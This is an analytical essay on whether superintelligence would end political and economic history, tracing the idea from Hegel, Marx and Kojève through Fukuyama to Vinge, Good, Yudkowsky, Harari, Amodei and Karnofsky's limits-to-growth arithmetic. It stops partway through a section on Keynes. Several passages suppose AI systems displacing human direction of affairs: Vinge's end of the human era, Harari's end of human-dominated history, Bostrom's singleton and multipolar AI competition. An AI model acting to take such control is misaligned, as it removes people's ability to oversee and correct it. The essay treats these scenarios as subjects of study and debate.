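# Whether superintelligence would end political and economic history or only change its character

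## What "the end of history" has meant

In its classic form, the end of history is the philosophical idea that the succession of political and economic systems ends with a final one, after which events continue but no new system takes over. Philosophers have argued about it for two hundred years. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask, more concretely, whether political and economic history will stop or continue with a different character if people build machines far more capable than themselves. Some expect an end to scarcity and one settled order. Others expect new agents and new conflicts, and still others doubt that even very capable machines would escape politics and material limits.

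Several terms recur in this debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is one or more AI systems that far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. That authority could be a world government or a machine. In a multipolar world, several independent powers, human or artificial, remain after superintelligence arrives. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has nearly all the technological capabilities that physics allows. Lock-in means that values, institutions or a distribution of power, whether good or bad, become fixed for a very long time.

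### Freedom, class and the state

The idea that worldly history has its own overall meaning and goal goes back to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, the historian Moyn writes in *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man* (2026). Hegel lectured on world history in Berlin in the 1820s, and he took its subject to be people's growing awareness that they are free. In his account, one man was free in the despotisms of the ancient East, while in Greece and Rome some people were free and kept slaves. Christian Europe arrived at the principle that everyone is free simply by being human, then took many centuries to build it into its laws.

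In Hegel's account, history moves forward through dialectic. Liberal Currents' *Fukuyama Fails to Answer the Basic Questions of Liberal Political Theory*, a critical essay, explains that an idea that captures only one side of its object runs into contradiction when people try to live by it, and a fuller idea replaces it while keeping what was right in the old one. A society that prizes freedom but keeps slaves faces such a contradiction. The process could end with a society in which everyone is free, because that contradiction would be resolved. Hegel's readers still dispute whether he thought it had ended in his own day. He called America the land of the future but declined to say what would happen there, because he held that philosophy deals with what has been and what is.

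Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels kept the structure of this story but made it about economic production. They saw history as a sequence of ways of producing things. In each, one class owned the means of production and another worked for it, until conflict between them brought the arrangement down. Capitalism would be the last system divided in this way. Marx wrote in 1859 that capitalism closes the *prehistory* of human society. He expected people to make their history deliberately after that.

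Engels argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) that the state exists to hold one class down on behalf of another. Once classes had gone, the state would die away, and the administration of things would replace the government of persons. People would still have to decide how much steel to make, but Engels expected them to decide it as engineers do. His argument works only if all political conflict is ultimately class conflict. If people also quarrel over religion, rank or borders, some government of persons would remain. Engels also did not believe in a final state of society. In his 1886 essay on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, he wrote that a perfect society can exist only in the imagination.

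### Kojève and the struggle for recognition

The phrase reached the twentieth century largely through Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s and later, as an official, helped build the European Community. Kojève based his reading of Hegel's whole system on a short passage of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* about recognition, which means being acknowledged by others as having worth.

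Liberal Currents describes a fight between two people who each want the other's recognition but do not want to give it back. Each risks his life to force the other to yield. The one who prefers to live becomes the slave, and the winner becomes the master. The master gains recognition, but it is worth little to him because he extorted it from someone he dominates. The slave has none, although he is the one whose work makes things and remakes the world. He will therefore fight again, and on Kojève's reading this goes on until everybody recognises everybody else.

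Kojève said, half in jest, that history ended in 1806, when Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena and carried the principles of the French Revolution into the middle of old Europe. Only four years earlier, Napoleon had sent an army to restore slavery in the French Caribbean. Kojève knew that wars and revolutions had continued after Jena. According to 24 Chasa's *За Франсис Фукуяма краят на историята никога не е означавал край на*, a Bulgarian account of a *Guardian* interview with Francis Fukuyama, he meant that a principle had appeared which no other could surpass in satisfying the people who live under it, and that it was only a matter of time before it won everywhere.

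Hegel expected states to keep fighting wars, but Kojève thought that war would stop too. In a footnote to his published lectures, he drew the bleak conclusion that people with nothing left to fight for would live on as contented animals. He later had second thoughts. The podcaster Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, recalls that Kojève visited Japan in 1959 and saw what he took to be a society already at the end of history, where an aristocracy long at peace had turned its ambition to flower arranging and Noh theatre.

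### What Fukuyama claimed

Fukuyama was a little-known analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when he revived the idea as communism was failing in Europe. Fukuyama (1989), in *Have we reached the end of history?*, suggested that the world might be seeing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as "the final form of human government". He saw liberal democracy's victory as mainly one of ideas. The magazine *The National Interest* published the argument that summer as "The End of History?", and in 1992 he expanded it into a book, *The End of History and the Last Man*.

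The book describes two forces that drive history, one of which is modern natural science. States that fall behind in technology lose wars, so rivalry forces them to modernise, and an advanced economy needs a division of labour so intricate that markets manage it better than planners do. As Liberal Currents points out, Fukuyama conceded that this force leads to capitalism and prosperity but not to democracy, since an efficient dictatorship can keep consumers happy.

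He therefore needed the other motor, the desire for recognition, which he called *thymos*, Plato's word for spiritedness. It explains why people risk death in front of tanks when they could stay at home. It takes two forms, the wish to be treated as an equal and the wish to stand above others. Dictatorships of left and right fail because they set an elite over everyone else. Liberal democracy, in Fukuyama's view, satisfies the wish for equality through rights and gives ambitious people an outlet in elections and business. An October 2026 review of his memoir *In the Realm of the Last Man* in the American magazine *Reason* quotes his list of these rights: to speak, to associate, to believe, and to share in power through the vote.

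His claim is that no better form of government than liberal democracy remains to be found. He never claimed that events would stop or that every country would soon be a democracy, though he told Walker that he has largely learnt to ignore the people who think he did. The 1989 essay ends by calling the end of history "a very sad time", with little use for courage or imagination. He does not expect peace, either. He sides with Hegel over Kojève on war because he thinks that people who have comfort and safety will go looking for a struggle.

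By 2026 he had loosened the claim a little. In an interview with the British magazine Prospect, he described a generational cycle. He said that living under an illiberal government is one of the strongest reasons people have for believing in liberalism, and that young Poles, for example, have never lived under a dictatorship. The end of history may therefore be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which countries try illiberal government, find out how bad it is and return to liberalism. The interviewer remarked that a cycle is not an ending in any ordinary sense. It is still compatible with the original claim if people keep returning because they find nothing better. But the thesis becomes harder to test, because a defender can describe any retreat of democracy as a phase.

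Fukuyama told Walker that he would give up the liberal democratic model if, in another fifty years, China were the leading power, as the United States has been, and everybody wanted to copy it. He added that the world was halfway there, which he blamed on the failures of democracies as much as on China's success. He repeated the concession in 2026, according to Newsbomb's *Από το τέλος της ιστορίας στον τελευταίο άνθρωπο*, a Greek report on the same *Guardian* interview.

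Liberal Currents raises an older difficulty, the problem of induction. Fukuyama starts from a trend toward democracy that runs from the French Revolution to 1992, but anyone extrapolating in 1940 would have expected democracy to lose, and the trend of the past fifteen years has again been away from democracy. This objection seems right about the trend. Fukuyama's argument from recognition doesn't rest only on the trend, but it does assume that no other regime, including one nobody has yet tried, could satisfy the desire for recognition.

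### Reason as the thing that stops history

A less familiar group of writers also expected history to end, but for reasons that have little to do with freedom or recognition. One was Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician who helped found mathematical economics and who made his argument in the 1860s and 1870s. He saw history as a stage between societies that run on instinct and custom and a later society that runs on calculation. During that stage, an accident such as a king dying young or a general losing his nerve can change a country's course. He thought that as commerce, statistics and administration spread, these accidents would average out, much as deaths do for an insurance company. History would then shrink to an official gazette that records regulations, statistical returns and appointments.

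The American architect Roderick Seidenberg took this idea to its extreme in *Posthistoric Man* (1950). He treated history as the passage from life under instinct to life under intelligence. Intelligence works by organising, he argued, and organising one activity requires organising the activities connected to it. A railway, for instance, needs timetables, and timetables require every town to keep the same time. Seidenberg thought this process was irreversible. He pictured it ending in a society as fixed as an ant colony, where consciousness would fade because there was nothing left to decide.

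In a 1961 essay, the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen argued that a field of culture crystallises once people have worked out all its basic possibilities. He called the resulting condition *posthistoire*, a word he took from the Belgian socialist Hendrik de Man, who connected it with Cournot. Gehlen believed political thought had already crystallised. He expected revivals, refinements and plenty of surface activity, but no new ideology on the scale of the old ones.

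These forecasts have a poor record so far. The half-century after Cournot's death in 1877 brought the First World War and the Russian Revolution, which do not fit his prediction that history would shrink to a gazette. A critic of Gehlen can cite either the rise of green parties or the Islamic Republic of Iran, both of which came after he wrote. The mechanism is still worth keeping in mind, because it makes intelligence itself the cause of the halt, and because the halt need not be good. Cournot's administered society is much like the one Engels promised, except that Engels expected people to be free in it, while Cournot expected only that it would run smoothly.

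### Fukuyama's condition: technology has to stop first

Fukuyama himself doubts that history is over. In *Our Posthuman Future*, his 2002 book on biotechnology, he wrote that the one objection to his thesis he could not refute was that history cannot end unless science does. He argues that liberal democracy is the best form of government because it satisfies what human beings want. Regimes that used labour camps and propaganda to make people want something else failed because human nature resisted them, but drugs or gene editing might succeed. He also worries that elites will come to differ from everyone else genetically as well as socially. He told Walker that liberalism and democracy both start from human equality and could not survive a general belief that there are different categories of human being.

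When Walker described the weakness of the thesis in those terms, Fukuyama said he had meant something broader. He argued that all technology has large social consequences, so technology in general drives history, and political forms will keep changing as long as technology does. He gave examples from outside genetics. Heavy industry and mass production in the nineteenth century concentrated power and strengthened central government. Many people expected the internet to help democracy by spreading information, and power with it. He thinks it spread information too well, and that democracies now lack any source of fact that all their citizens accept.

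The condition contains two separate claims. Changing human nature would change which form of government is best, since the standard of judgement is what people want, while changing industry or the flow of information would change which forms can survive. The internet example supports the second claim, because a democracy whose citizens share no facts may collapse and still have been the best form to aim for. Superintelligence could plausibly change which form is best, by changing what people are or adding new beings with different wants, and also which forms can survive, by changing what a state needs to last.

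Fukuyama argues that history cannot end unless technological development does, and he takes this as a reason to expect more history, since technology shows no sign of stopping. But a technologically mature civilisation, one that had attained nearly everything physics allows, would have little technology left to develop, so it would meet his condition. History could then end, but it might not, because boredom, rivalry and the wish for recognition might keep politics moving even without new inventions.

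He told Walker that life extension would be a disaster for society, because societies change when one generation replaces another, and he cited Castro and Franco as rulers who lasted well past their time. If he is right, some inventions would slow history down instead of driving it forward.

### Four senses and a separate claim

The traditions above supply two distinct meanings of the phrase, and the prospect of superintelligence adds two more. People often make a further claim alongside them, although it concerns the present. Two examples in the table come from Fukuyama's conversation with Walker. Fukuyama compared forecasting AI to asking Thomas Edison what electricity would be doing in a hundred years, and guessed that Edison would have foreseen almost none of it. When they discussed the cost of ageing populations, Walker suggested that AGI might arrive just in time to rescue governments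 from it, and Fukuyama replied, "Well, maybe."

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End as goal | People have found the best form of society, although events go on | Fukuyama on liberal democracy |
| End as standstill | The basic political and economic order stops changing, whether it is good or bad | Cournot's society of pure administration |
| End of the human part | History goes on but people no longer direct it | AI systems run the companies, armies and ministries, and compete with one another |
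| End of foresight | Nobody can predict anything useful past a certain point | Edison on the next century of electricity |
| Irrelevance claim | Superintelligence would make today's political and economic concerns pointless | AGI makes the quarrel over pensions moot |

None of the five entails any of the others. One can show this by finding, for each, a possible world in which it alone is true.

Fukuyama's 2026 position describes a world where history has an end in the sense of a goal. The best form of government is known, but countries keep leaving it and returning to it. People remain in charge throughout, the cycle is regular enough to forecast, and who wins the next election matters a great deal.

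Suppose a human dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to keep its order unchanged for ten thousand years. This would be a vile standstill, but people would still direct it, and its future would be all too predictable. The political struggles just before the takeover would have been the most important in history, because they decided who imposed that order. Anyone who argues that lock-in makes the politics before it irrelevant has to answer this case.

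The human part of history can also end without a standstill. In a multipolar world of competing AI systems, the order might shift constantly without ever becoming good, while an outsider could predict its broad course from the competition for energy and land. Laws that people pass now, on property or on what machines may own, might determine whether humans live decently in that world.

Nobody in Mainz in 1450 could have predicted what printing would do to Europe over the next two centuries, but that ignorance did not limit what could happen. Europeans kept directing their affairs and overturning their institutions without finding the best form of society, and their existing quarrels over the pope's authority became more important.

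Finally, the irrelevance claim could be true even if history continued in every sense. Seventeenth-century Europeans killed each other over which church a prince belonged to. Most of their descendants no longer care about that and now fight about other things. If cheap energy and a cure for ageing made today's disputes over oil and pensions irrelevant too, and other advances resolved the rest of today's political issues, people might still be running an unsettled and partly predictable politics concerned with new issues.

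## How writers on the technological future use the phrase

Writers on technology rarely distinguish these senses. Many don't use the word "history" and speak instead of a singularity, a last invention or the end of an era. They are still making claims about what would stop, and they often describe two kinds of ending at once.

### The limit of prediction

The usage is usually traced to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary in which Ulam (1958) recalled talking with his friend, a Hungarian-born mathematician and computer pioneer, about how technology kept accelerating. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue.

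The term comes from the mathematics of functions of complex numbers. The function 1/*z* has a simpler kind of singularity at zero, where it grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often, however small the region around it. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann, who knew ancient history in great detail, forecast politics by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation works out a function over a wide region from its values in a small one, but it cannot supply a value at an essential singularity. Ulam does not link the two remarks, but together they describe a forecaster who extends the past forward until he reaches a point where the method fails and he can no longer foresee what happens.

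The words about human affairs could also have a stronger meaning, that events would stop altogether. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, describes the singularity as something nobody could predict from what came before, and adds that it might be another name for doomsday. Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr. Strangelove* notes that people still debate whether von Neumann meant it positively or negatively. His own writing favours the weaker reading. According to The Free Press, an American magazine, his 1955 article "Can We Survive Technology?" dealt with new weapons, a warming climate and the finite size of the Earth, and he wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end.

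Ulam's report doesn't mention intelligent machines, but later writers have read them into it. For example, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that von Neumann foresaw machines that improve their own design.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, tied the singularity to superintelligent machines. A reviewer of Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow's *The Rapture of the Nerds* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* quotes his image of "an opaque wall across the future" and remarks that any vision of what lies behind the wall is as good as any other. Vinge reasoned that to work out exactly what a much cleverer mind will do, a person would have to be about as clever. But the reviewer's remark goes too far, because a weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win.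 Knowing what a superintelligence wanted might likewise allow some forecasts about the outcome, though not about how it would be reached.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick calls the same event the Spike. In *Terrible Angels*, Broderick (2012) suggests that present troubles may be a blip on a curve of change that is still remaking the future. He pictures technological progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the one before it flattens, so that the pace keeps rising and forecasters have no familiar pattern to follow. If he is right, human history is no guide to the future, though humans could still be part of it. But the series of S-curves is itself a pattern, and someone who believed in it could forecast continued acceleration without knowing what the next curve would be.

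A February 2026 newspaper column, Mint's *The end of history as a guide*, uses the phrase in the same sense. The columnist says that Fukuyama's critics missed his point when they cited wars and coups, but borrows his phrase to make a different point, that the past is becoming less useful as a guide because AI is improving exponentially. This claim still relies on the past, because inferring a sharp break from falling error rates means using a recent trend to predict what comes next.

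### Whose history ends

Other texts concern who invents and governs. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

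Good's argument requires the machines to go on inventing, so technology would not then be complete, although the phrase can sound as if it would be. Only the human part of one activity, invention, would end, and because Good made the machines' docility a condition, people would still be in charge.

In a 1993 paper, Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that soon afterwards "the human era" would end. He thought such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His paper combines the end of humans' part in history with the end of their ability to foresee it. The human era had not ended when the thirty years ran out in 2023, but his claim about what superhuman intelligence would do does not depend on the date.

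In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated how the intelligence explosion might unfold. Human researchers had been doubling computing speed about every two years. He imagined machines as capable as people taking over the research, running on the computers they improve. The first doubling would take two years. The machines would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point computing speed would, on paper, become infinite.

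The argument works only if each doubling of speed takes the same amount of research. If each one takes twice as much as the one before, faster thinking and harder problems cancel out, and speed keeps doubling every two years. Physical limits would stop the series in any case. Yudkowsky later labelled the essay obsolete. Like Vinge's paper, the essay combines two endings. Human minds stop being the best available, and nobody can say what the better ones will do.

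The historian Yuval Noah Harari distinguished the senses more clearly in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*. He warned of the end of human history, then added, "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part." Harari defines history as the interaction between biological needs, such as food and sex, and cultural creations, such as religions and laws. If AI systems start producing the stories and laws, that interaction continues, but people no longer supply the culture.

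Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, would deny that the human part of history has to end. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, information builds up in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, which he expected to begin with the singularity around 2045, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the matter of the universe. Kurzweil counts the merged beings as human, so for him people still make history. Harari draws the boundary of "human" differently, so the two could watch the same events and disagree about whether the human part had ended. The sixth epoch is also a culmination, which brings it close to an "end" in the sense of a goal, but that goal is a state of the cosmos, and his scheme doesn't identify a best form of government.

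### History restarted, and history won

Two recent writers use the phrase in the opposite way, to say that AI will restart history. In a March 2023 blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that Americans had spent his lifetime in a calm interval, with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology. He wrote that hardly anyone alive was ready for "moving" history. The ending he rejects is a standstill, and only some countries experienced it. People who lived through the same decades in China or Poland saw the basic order change more than once.

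Cowen also argued in his post that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology, and he used this claim to discount arguments that AI might destroy humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Cowen had moved from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will probably be fine". The objection is sound, because complete ignorance gives no more reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one.

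The phrase "recommencement of History" in the title of Walker's interview with Fukuyama concerns a different ending, the end of history in Fukuyama's sense. It implies that the search for the best form of government had ended and that AGI would reopen it. Cowen's claim could be true even if Walker's is false, because a century of upheaval might still leave liberal democracy as the best form of government available.

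Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows most directly from Fukuyama. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, which they might turn into a durable advantage over autocracies.

The phrase combines two senses of the end of history, a goal and a standstill. Amodei argues that ordinary moral intuitions, followed to their conclusion, lead to democracy and the rule of law, which makes liberal democracy a goal in Fukuyama's sense. The word "eternal" adds that the balance of power would not change. Fukuyama relied on liberal democracy's appeal to its own citizens, while Amodei relies largely on a technological lead. Such a lead might protect democracies from foreign autocrats, but it would not stop their own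 leaders from dismantling them.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett (2026), a researcher at Columbia University, reads the phrase more harshly, as a prediction that liberal democracy will triumph globally and permanently. That overstates what Amodei wrote. Amodei said that his strategy could lead there on an optimistic view, and that he saw no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy. Barkett himself quotes a sentence in which Amodei qualifies the tendency toward democracy with "if not inevitably". Barkett is right, though, that "eternal" is an odd word to use in an essay that discusses the fragility of democracy at length.

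### Who makes history, and out of what

Scholars who study these texts as political thought have asked who is supposed to bring about the new age. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) examines mainly American writing since the 1960s by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. She finds three pictures of the future, each tied to a liberal idea of who or what makes history. In the picture she calls Promethean, individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves make history. In the spontaneous picture, markets do so by putting scattered knowledge in order, and in the scalar picture, history is made by rationally adding up everyone's interests over the long term. These ideas partly conflict. For example, a market has no overall plan, but someone has to add up everyone's long-term interests.

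In their essay *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) write that transhumanists after the Cold War celebrated the victory of liberal capitalism and saw the rise of the digital as a "post-historical era", but disagreed about what politics should follow. The Extropians, a libertarian group that two students in California started in 1988, relied on the self-made individual and the market. Most of them wanted private contracts to replace the state, and some planned settlements at sea or in space where no government had jurisdiction.

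Bostrom was an early member of their circle, but his views diverged from theirs. He wanted states to cooperate against technologies that could destroy humanity, and he thought a superintelligence might eventually act as a singleton that coordinated everyone's values. Until then, he and his colleagues treated continuity in the distribution of wealth and power as worth preserving for anyone who dislikes sudden shifts in it. Bell and Taillandier conclude that his scenarios revolutionize only technology and leave the present international order in place.

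The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon makes a broader claim, that technological visions have changed what history means. Simon (2018) argues in *History Begins in the Future* that history was previously understood as development. In this view, a single subject, such as humanity or freedom, passes through stages but remains itself, and the future fulfils what the past already contained. The French philosopher Condorcet, for instance, divided history into ten epochs, the last still to come, and Simon observes that this tenth epoch gives even the first its significance. Kurzweil's six epochs work the same way.

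Simon contrasts development with what he calls unprecedented change, in which a new subject appears that could not have grown out of any past condition. Machines that outsmart people are one of his main examples. Historians usually respond to something new by looking for its precursors, as when writers on robots go back to medieval automata. Simon thinks this makes the new look familiar and hides what people find alarming about it. He proposes thinking of history as a series of such breaks, in which each new subject displaces the one before.

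Simon says that "unprecedented" describes how people perceive a change, not the change itself. Today's AI systems arguably do have a past, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, but this doesn't contradict his claim. His account is evidence about how Western societies imagine AI, and it leaves open what AI will do.

Simon thinks an end of history would close off the future in a way that unprecedented change would not. He is right if the end of history means a standstill, but he also applies the contrast to Fukuyama, as though finding the best form of government meant that nothing else could happen.

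Simon also holds that people have stopped acting on stories about a better future. His example of how they used to do so is Marxism, whose account of history made communism look achievable, while the hope of communism made that account worth acting on. In a companion article, *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* (2018), he argues that this combination broke down after the Second World War and that people now act mainly to avoid the worst. Much of the writing on AI risk fits that description, but the "eternal 1991" does not, because Amodei describes a best outcome, says humanity was already heading towards it, and proposes a strategy for reaching it sooner.

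### Destiny and the last age

Some critics object to all such talk, whichever ending it describes, because it benefits the people who use it. O'Sullivan's essay, published in Noema in December 2025, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives say that AGI is coming whether anyone likes it or not. Investors then fund it because it seems near, researchers move to where the money is, and governments hold back from regulating to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other AI research loses funding, and the prediction starts to come true because people acted on it. O'Sullivan adds that forecasts have long placed human-level AI about five to twenty years away, close enough to justify investment and far enough off to postpone accountability. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, makes the same complaint about a utopia that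 is always "just one round of investment away".

Barkett tries to show how the language works by comparing Amodei's essay with *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter piece that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on 23 September 2024. He finds four moves in both. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, but forecasts the cure of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Each presents AGI as the next step in a long natural sequence. Altman's goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. Each mentions risks without letting them change the forecast, and each describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his.

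Barkett argues that since two rivals with different styles wrote in the same way, the cause must lie at least partly in their companies' position. Two essays are weak evidence for that, especially without a comparison group. In 2005, Kurzweil presented the singularity as the next stage of a cosmic sequence, and he didn't run a frontier AI company, so at least that framing doesn't require running one. The companies may have inherited a way of talking that happens to suit them. Barkett makes no claim about whether readers believe what the essays say.

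An older criticism is that this is religion expressed in technical terms. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* mocked the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven in the last days. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, announces in the same spirit that "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" The scholarly version comes from the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that the modern idea of history as progress toward a goal was Christian teaching about the last things without God. Simon disagrees and thinks the idea was a new invention of the Enlightenment. Transhumanists do not always reject the comparison with religion. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) opens by tracing the wish to exceed human limits back to ancient burials and religious writings.

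The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished prophecies, which are forecasts of events that nobody can prevent, from technological predictions, which are forecasts of what will happen if people take certain steps. A typhoon warning is a prophecy, while a statement about what kind of shelter would withstand the typhoon is a technological prediction. The paper *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places writing on the singularity on the border between the two, because the singularity would be a product of human ingenuity but beyond human understanding.

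Defenders can reply that an idea can be true regardless of where it came from or who benefits from it. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe began in a very dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Measurements of the radiation left over from that early state eventually persuaded nearly all of them. A vaccine maker profits from the claim that its vaccine works, but a trial can test that claim. The critics don't really contest this point. Barkett sets aside whether the projections are accurate, and O'Sullivan says that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether AGI arrives.

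The reply does not answer all of the criticism. A commercial interest is a good reason to give less weight to a forecast that rests on an executive's word, and a weaker reason to doubt one that outsiders can test. O'Sullivan's account of how money and attention steer research also counts directly against the claim that superintelligence will come whatever anyone decides, since that claim is false if superintelligence depends on particular investments and laws. His account does not count against claims about what superintelligence would do to politics and economics if somebody built it.

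### From an unknown future to a fixed one

The different senses do the most damage when one argument uses two of them without saying so. None of the writers above makes the following argument in full, but a reader could easily assemble it from their phrases:

1. Superintelligence would bring a singularity, and a singularity is the end of history.
2. At the end of history, the basic political and economic order stops changing.
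3. So once superintelligence arrives, the basic order will stop changing.

The first premise is plausible if "the end of history" means the end of foresight, which is roughly what Vinge meant by his wall. The second is true by definition if the phrase means a standstill. Neither meaning supports both premises. Without the phrase, the argument is that nobody can predict anything useful about the world after superintelligence, that an order that has stopped changing does not change, and that the order will therefore stop changing. The conclusion doesn't follow. Connecting the premises would require assuming that whatever nobody can predict stays the same, but the weather changes even though nobody can predict it two months ahead.

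The first premise counts against the conclusion. If nobody can predict anything useful about the world after superintelligence, nobody can know whether the basic order will stop changing or keep changing, because either answer would be a useful prediction.

Someone who wants to keep the conclusion can weaken the premise and say that only the details are unforeseeable, as with the grandmaster's moves. The weaker premise allows for a standstill, but arguing for one requires separate support, such as a reason to think that a government or a machine could prevent every challenge to its rule.

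## The case that history would end

The case that superintelligence would end history combines claims about technology, abundance and political authority. Different writers supply the parts, and few of them defend the whole. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Changes in technology drive changes in the political and economic order.
2. Technology has a ceiling, because physics limits what anyone can build.
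3. Superintelligence would bring civilisation to that ceiling quickly.
4. The resulting abundance would solve the economic problem, which was John Maynard Keynes's name for the struggle to produce enough to live on.
5. A single authority, or an agreement that nobody can break, would end the contest between rival political orders.
6. So nothing would be left to drive history.

### Technology as the engine of history

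Marx gave the first premise its most famous form in 1847, when he wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Farming produced stores of grain that rulers could tax, and factories gathered workers in places where they could organise. Fukuyama accepts enough of this to say that history cannot end until technology stops.

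The long period before modern growth is a problem for this premise. Keynes (1930) observed in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in the civilised parts of the world barely changed between about 2000 BC and AD 1700. Almost everything that mattered at the end of that period, from the plough and the wheel to banking, was already known near its beginning. Yet in those centuries Athens set up a democracy, emperors replaced the Roman republic, and Christianity and Islam changed the laws of entire continents.

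A defender can reasonably answer that hunger and war drove much of this. But in that case, a ceiling on technology would not end history by itself. The argument also depends on abundance ending hunger and a single authority ending war.

### Why technology might have a ceiling

One argument for a ceiling on economic growth comes from *This Can't Go On*, by the American grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. He assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries, and so doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.

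Karnofsky then estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. He divides a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times the sun's, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support five or six economies the size of today's. Nobody could bring in more matter from another galaxy, because even light could not reach one in 8,200 years.

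The exact figures hardly matter, because even if the count of atoms were a million times too low, growth at 2% would use up the difference in about 700 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Some readers objected that wealth can grow without using more matter, since people can keep inventing better things to do with what they have. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately extravagant case. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy became a person who enjoyed a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass that total in about 9,150 years. (He gives the year ten times too many seconds, but correcting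 this brings the date forward by only about a century.) For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those years of life would have to become about 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky grants that this is not proof, since no law of physics limits how much a mind can value an experience. But even the reply *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario* accepts that 2% growth can't be expected to last 8,200 years.

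The calculation concerns the size of the economy, so it supports a ceiling on technology only indirectly. Better technology lets people get more out of the same matter and energy. If there is a limit to what anyone can get out of them, these improvements must eventually run out. People could still invent different ways of doing the same things equally well.

### How superintelligence would bring the ceiling closer

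Many people do not worry about a limit that is thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky describes readers who told him, in effect, to raise the subject again in a few thousand years. Superintelligence matters to the argument because it could bring us to the limit sooner.

The number of capable people now limits how much research gets done, and raising and training another one takes about twenty years. A machine researcher could be copied as fast as factories could make chips to run it. The copies might then find better ways to make chips, which would run more copies. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year could continue for at most about 250 years before reaching the limits he uses, and one doubling every month for at most 20 years.

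These figures are upper bounds on how long such growth could last, and they don't show that it would start. Experiments and construction might hold it back even if mental labor became very cheap. The speed of light also limits growth. Nobody could get more than 20 light years from Earth in 20 years, and only a hundred or so stars are that close, so an economy doubling every month would run out of matter much sooner than these bounds.

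The speed of light also means that a civilisation could reach technological maturity long before it ran out of new territory, though the argument tends to treat these two limits as one. It might learn nearly everything useful about technology within a century and then spend millions of years settling the galaxy, with new territory still to divide.

The third premise affects when history ends more than whether it does. If the other premises are true, slow growth would eventually end history without superintelligence.

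### Keynes's forecast and what came of it

Keynes wrote his essay during a depression, and he thought the pessimism of the time kept people from seeing a much longer trend. If capital grew by 2% a year, the world would have about seven and a half times as much of it in a century. Technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930.

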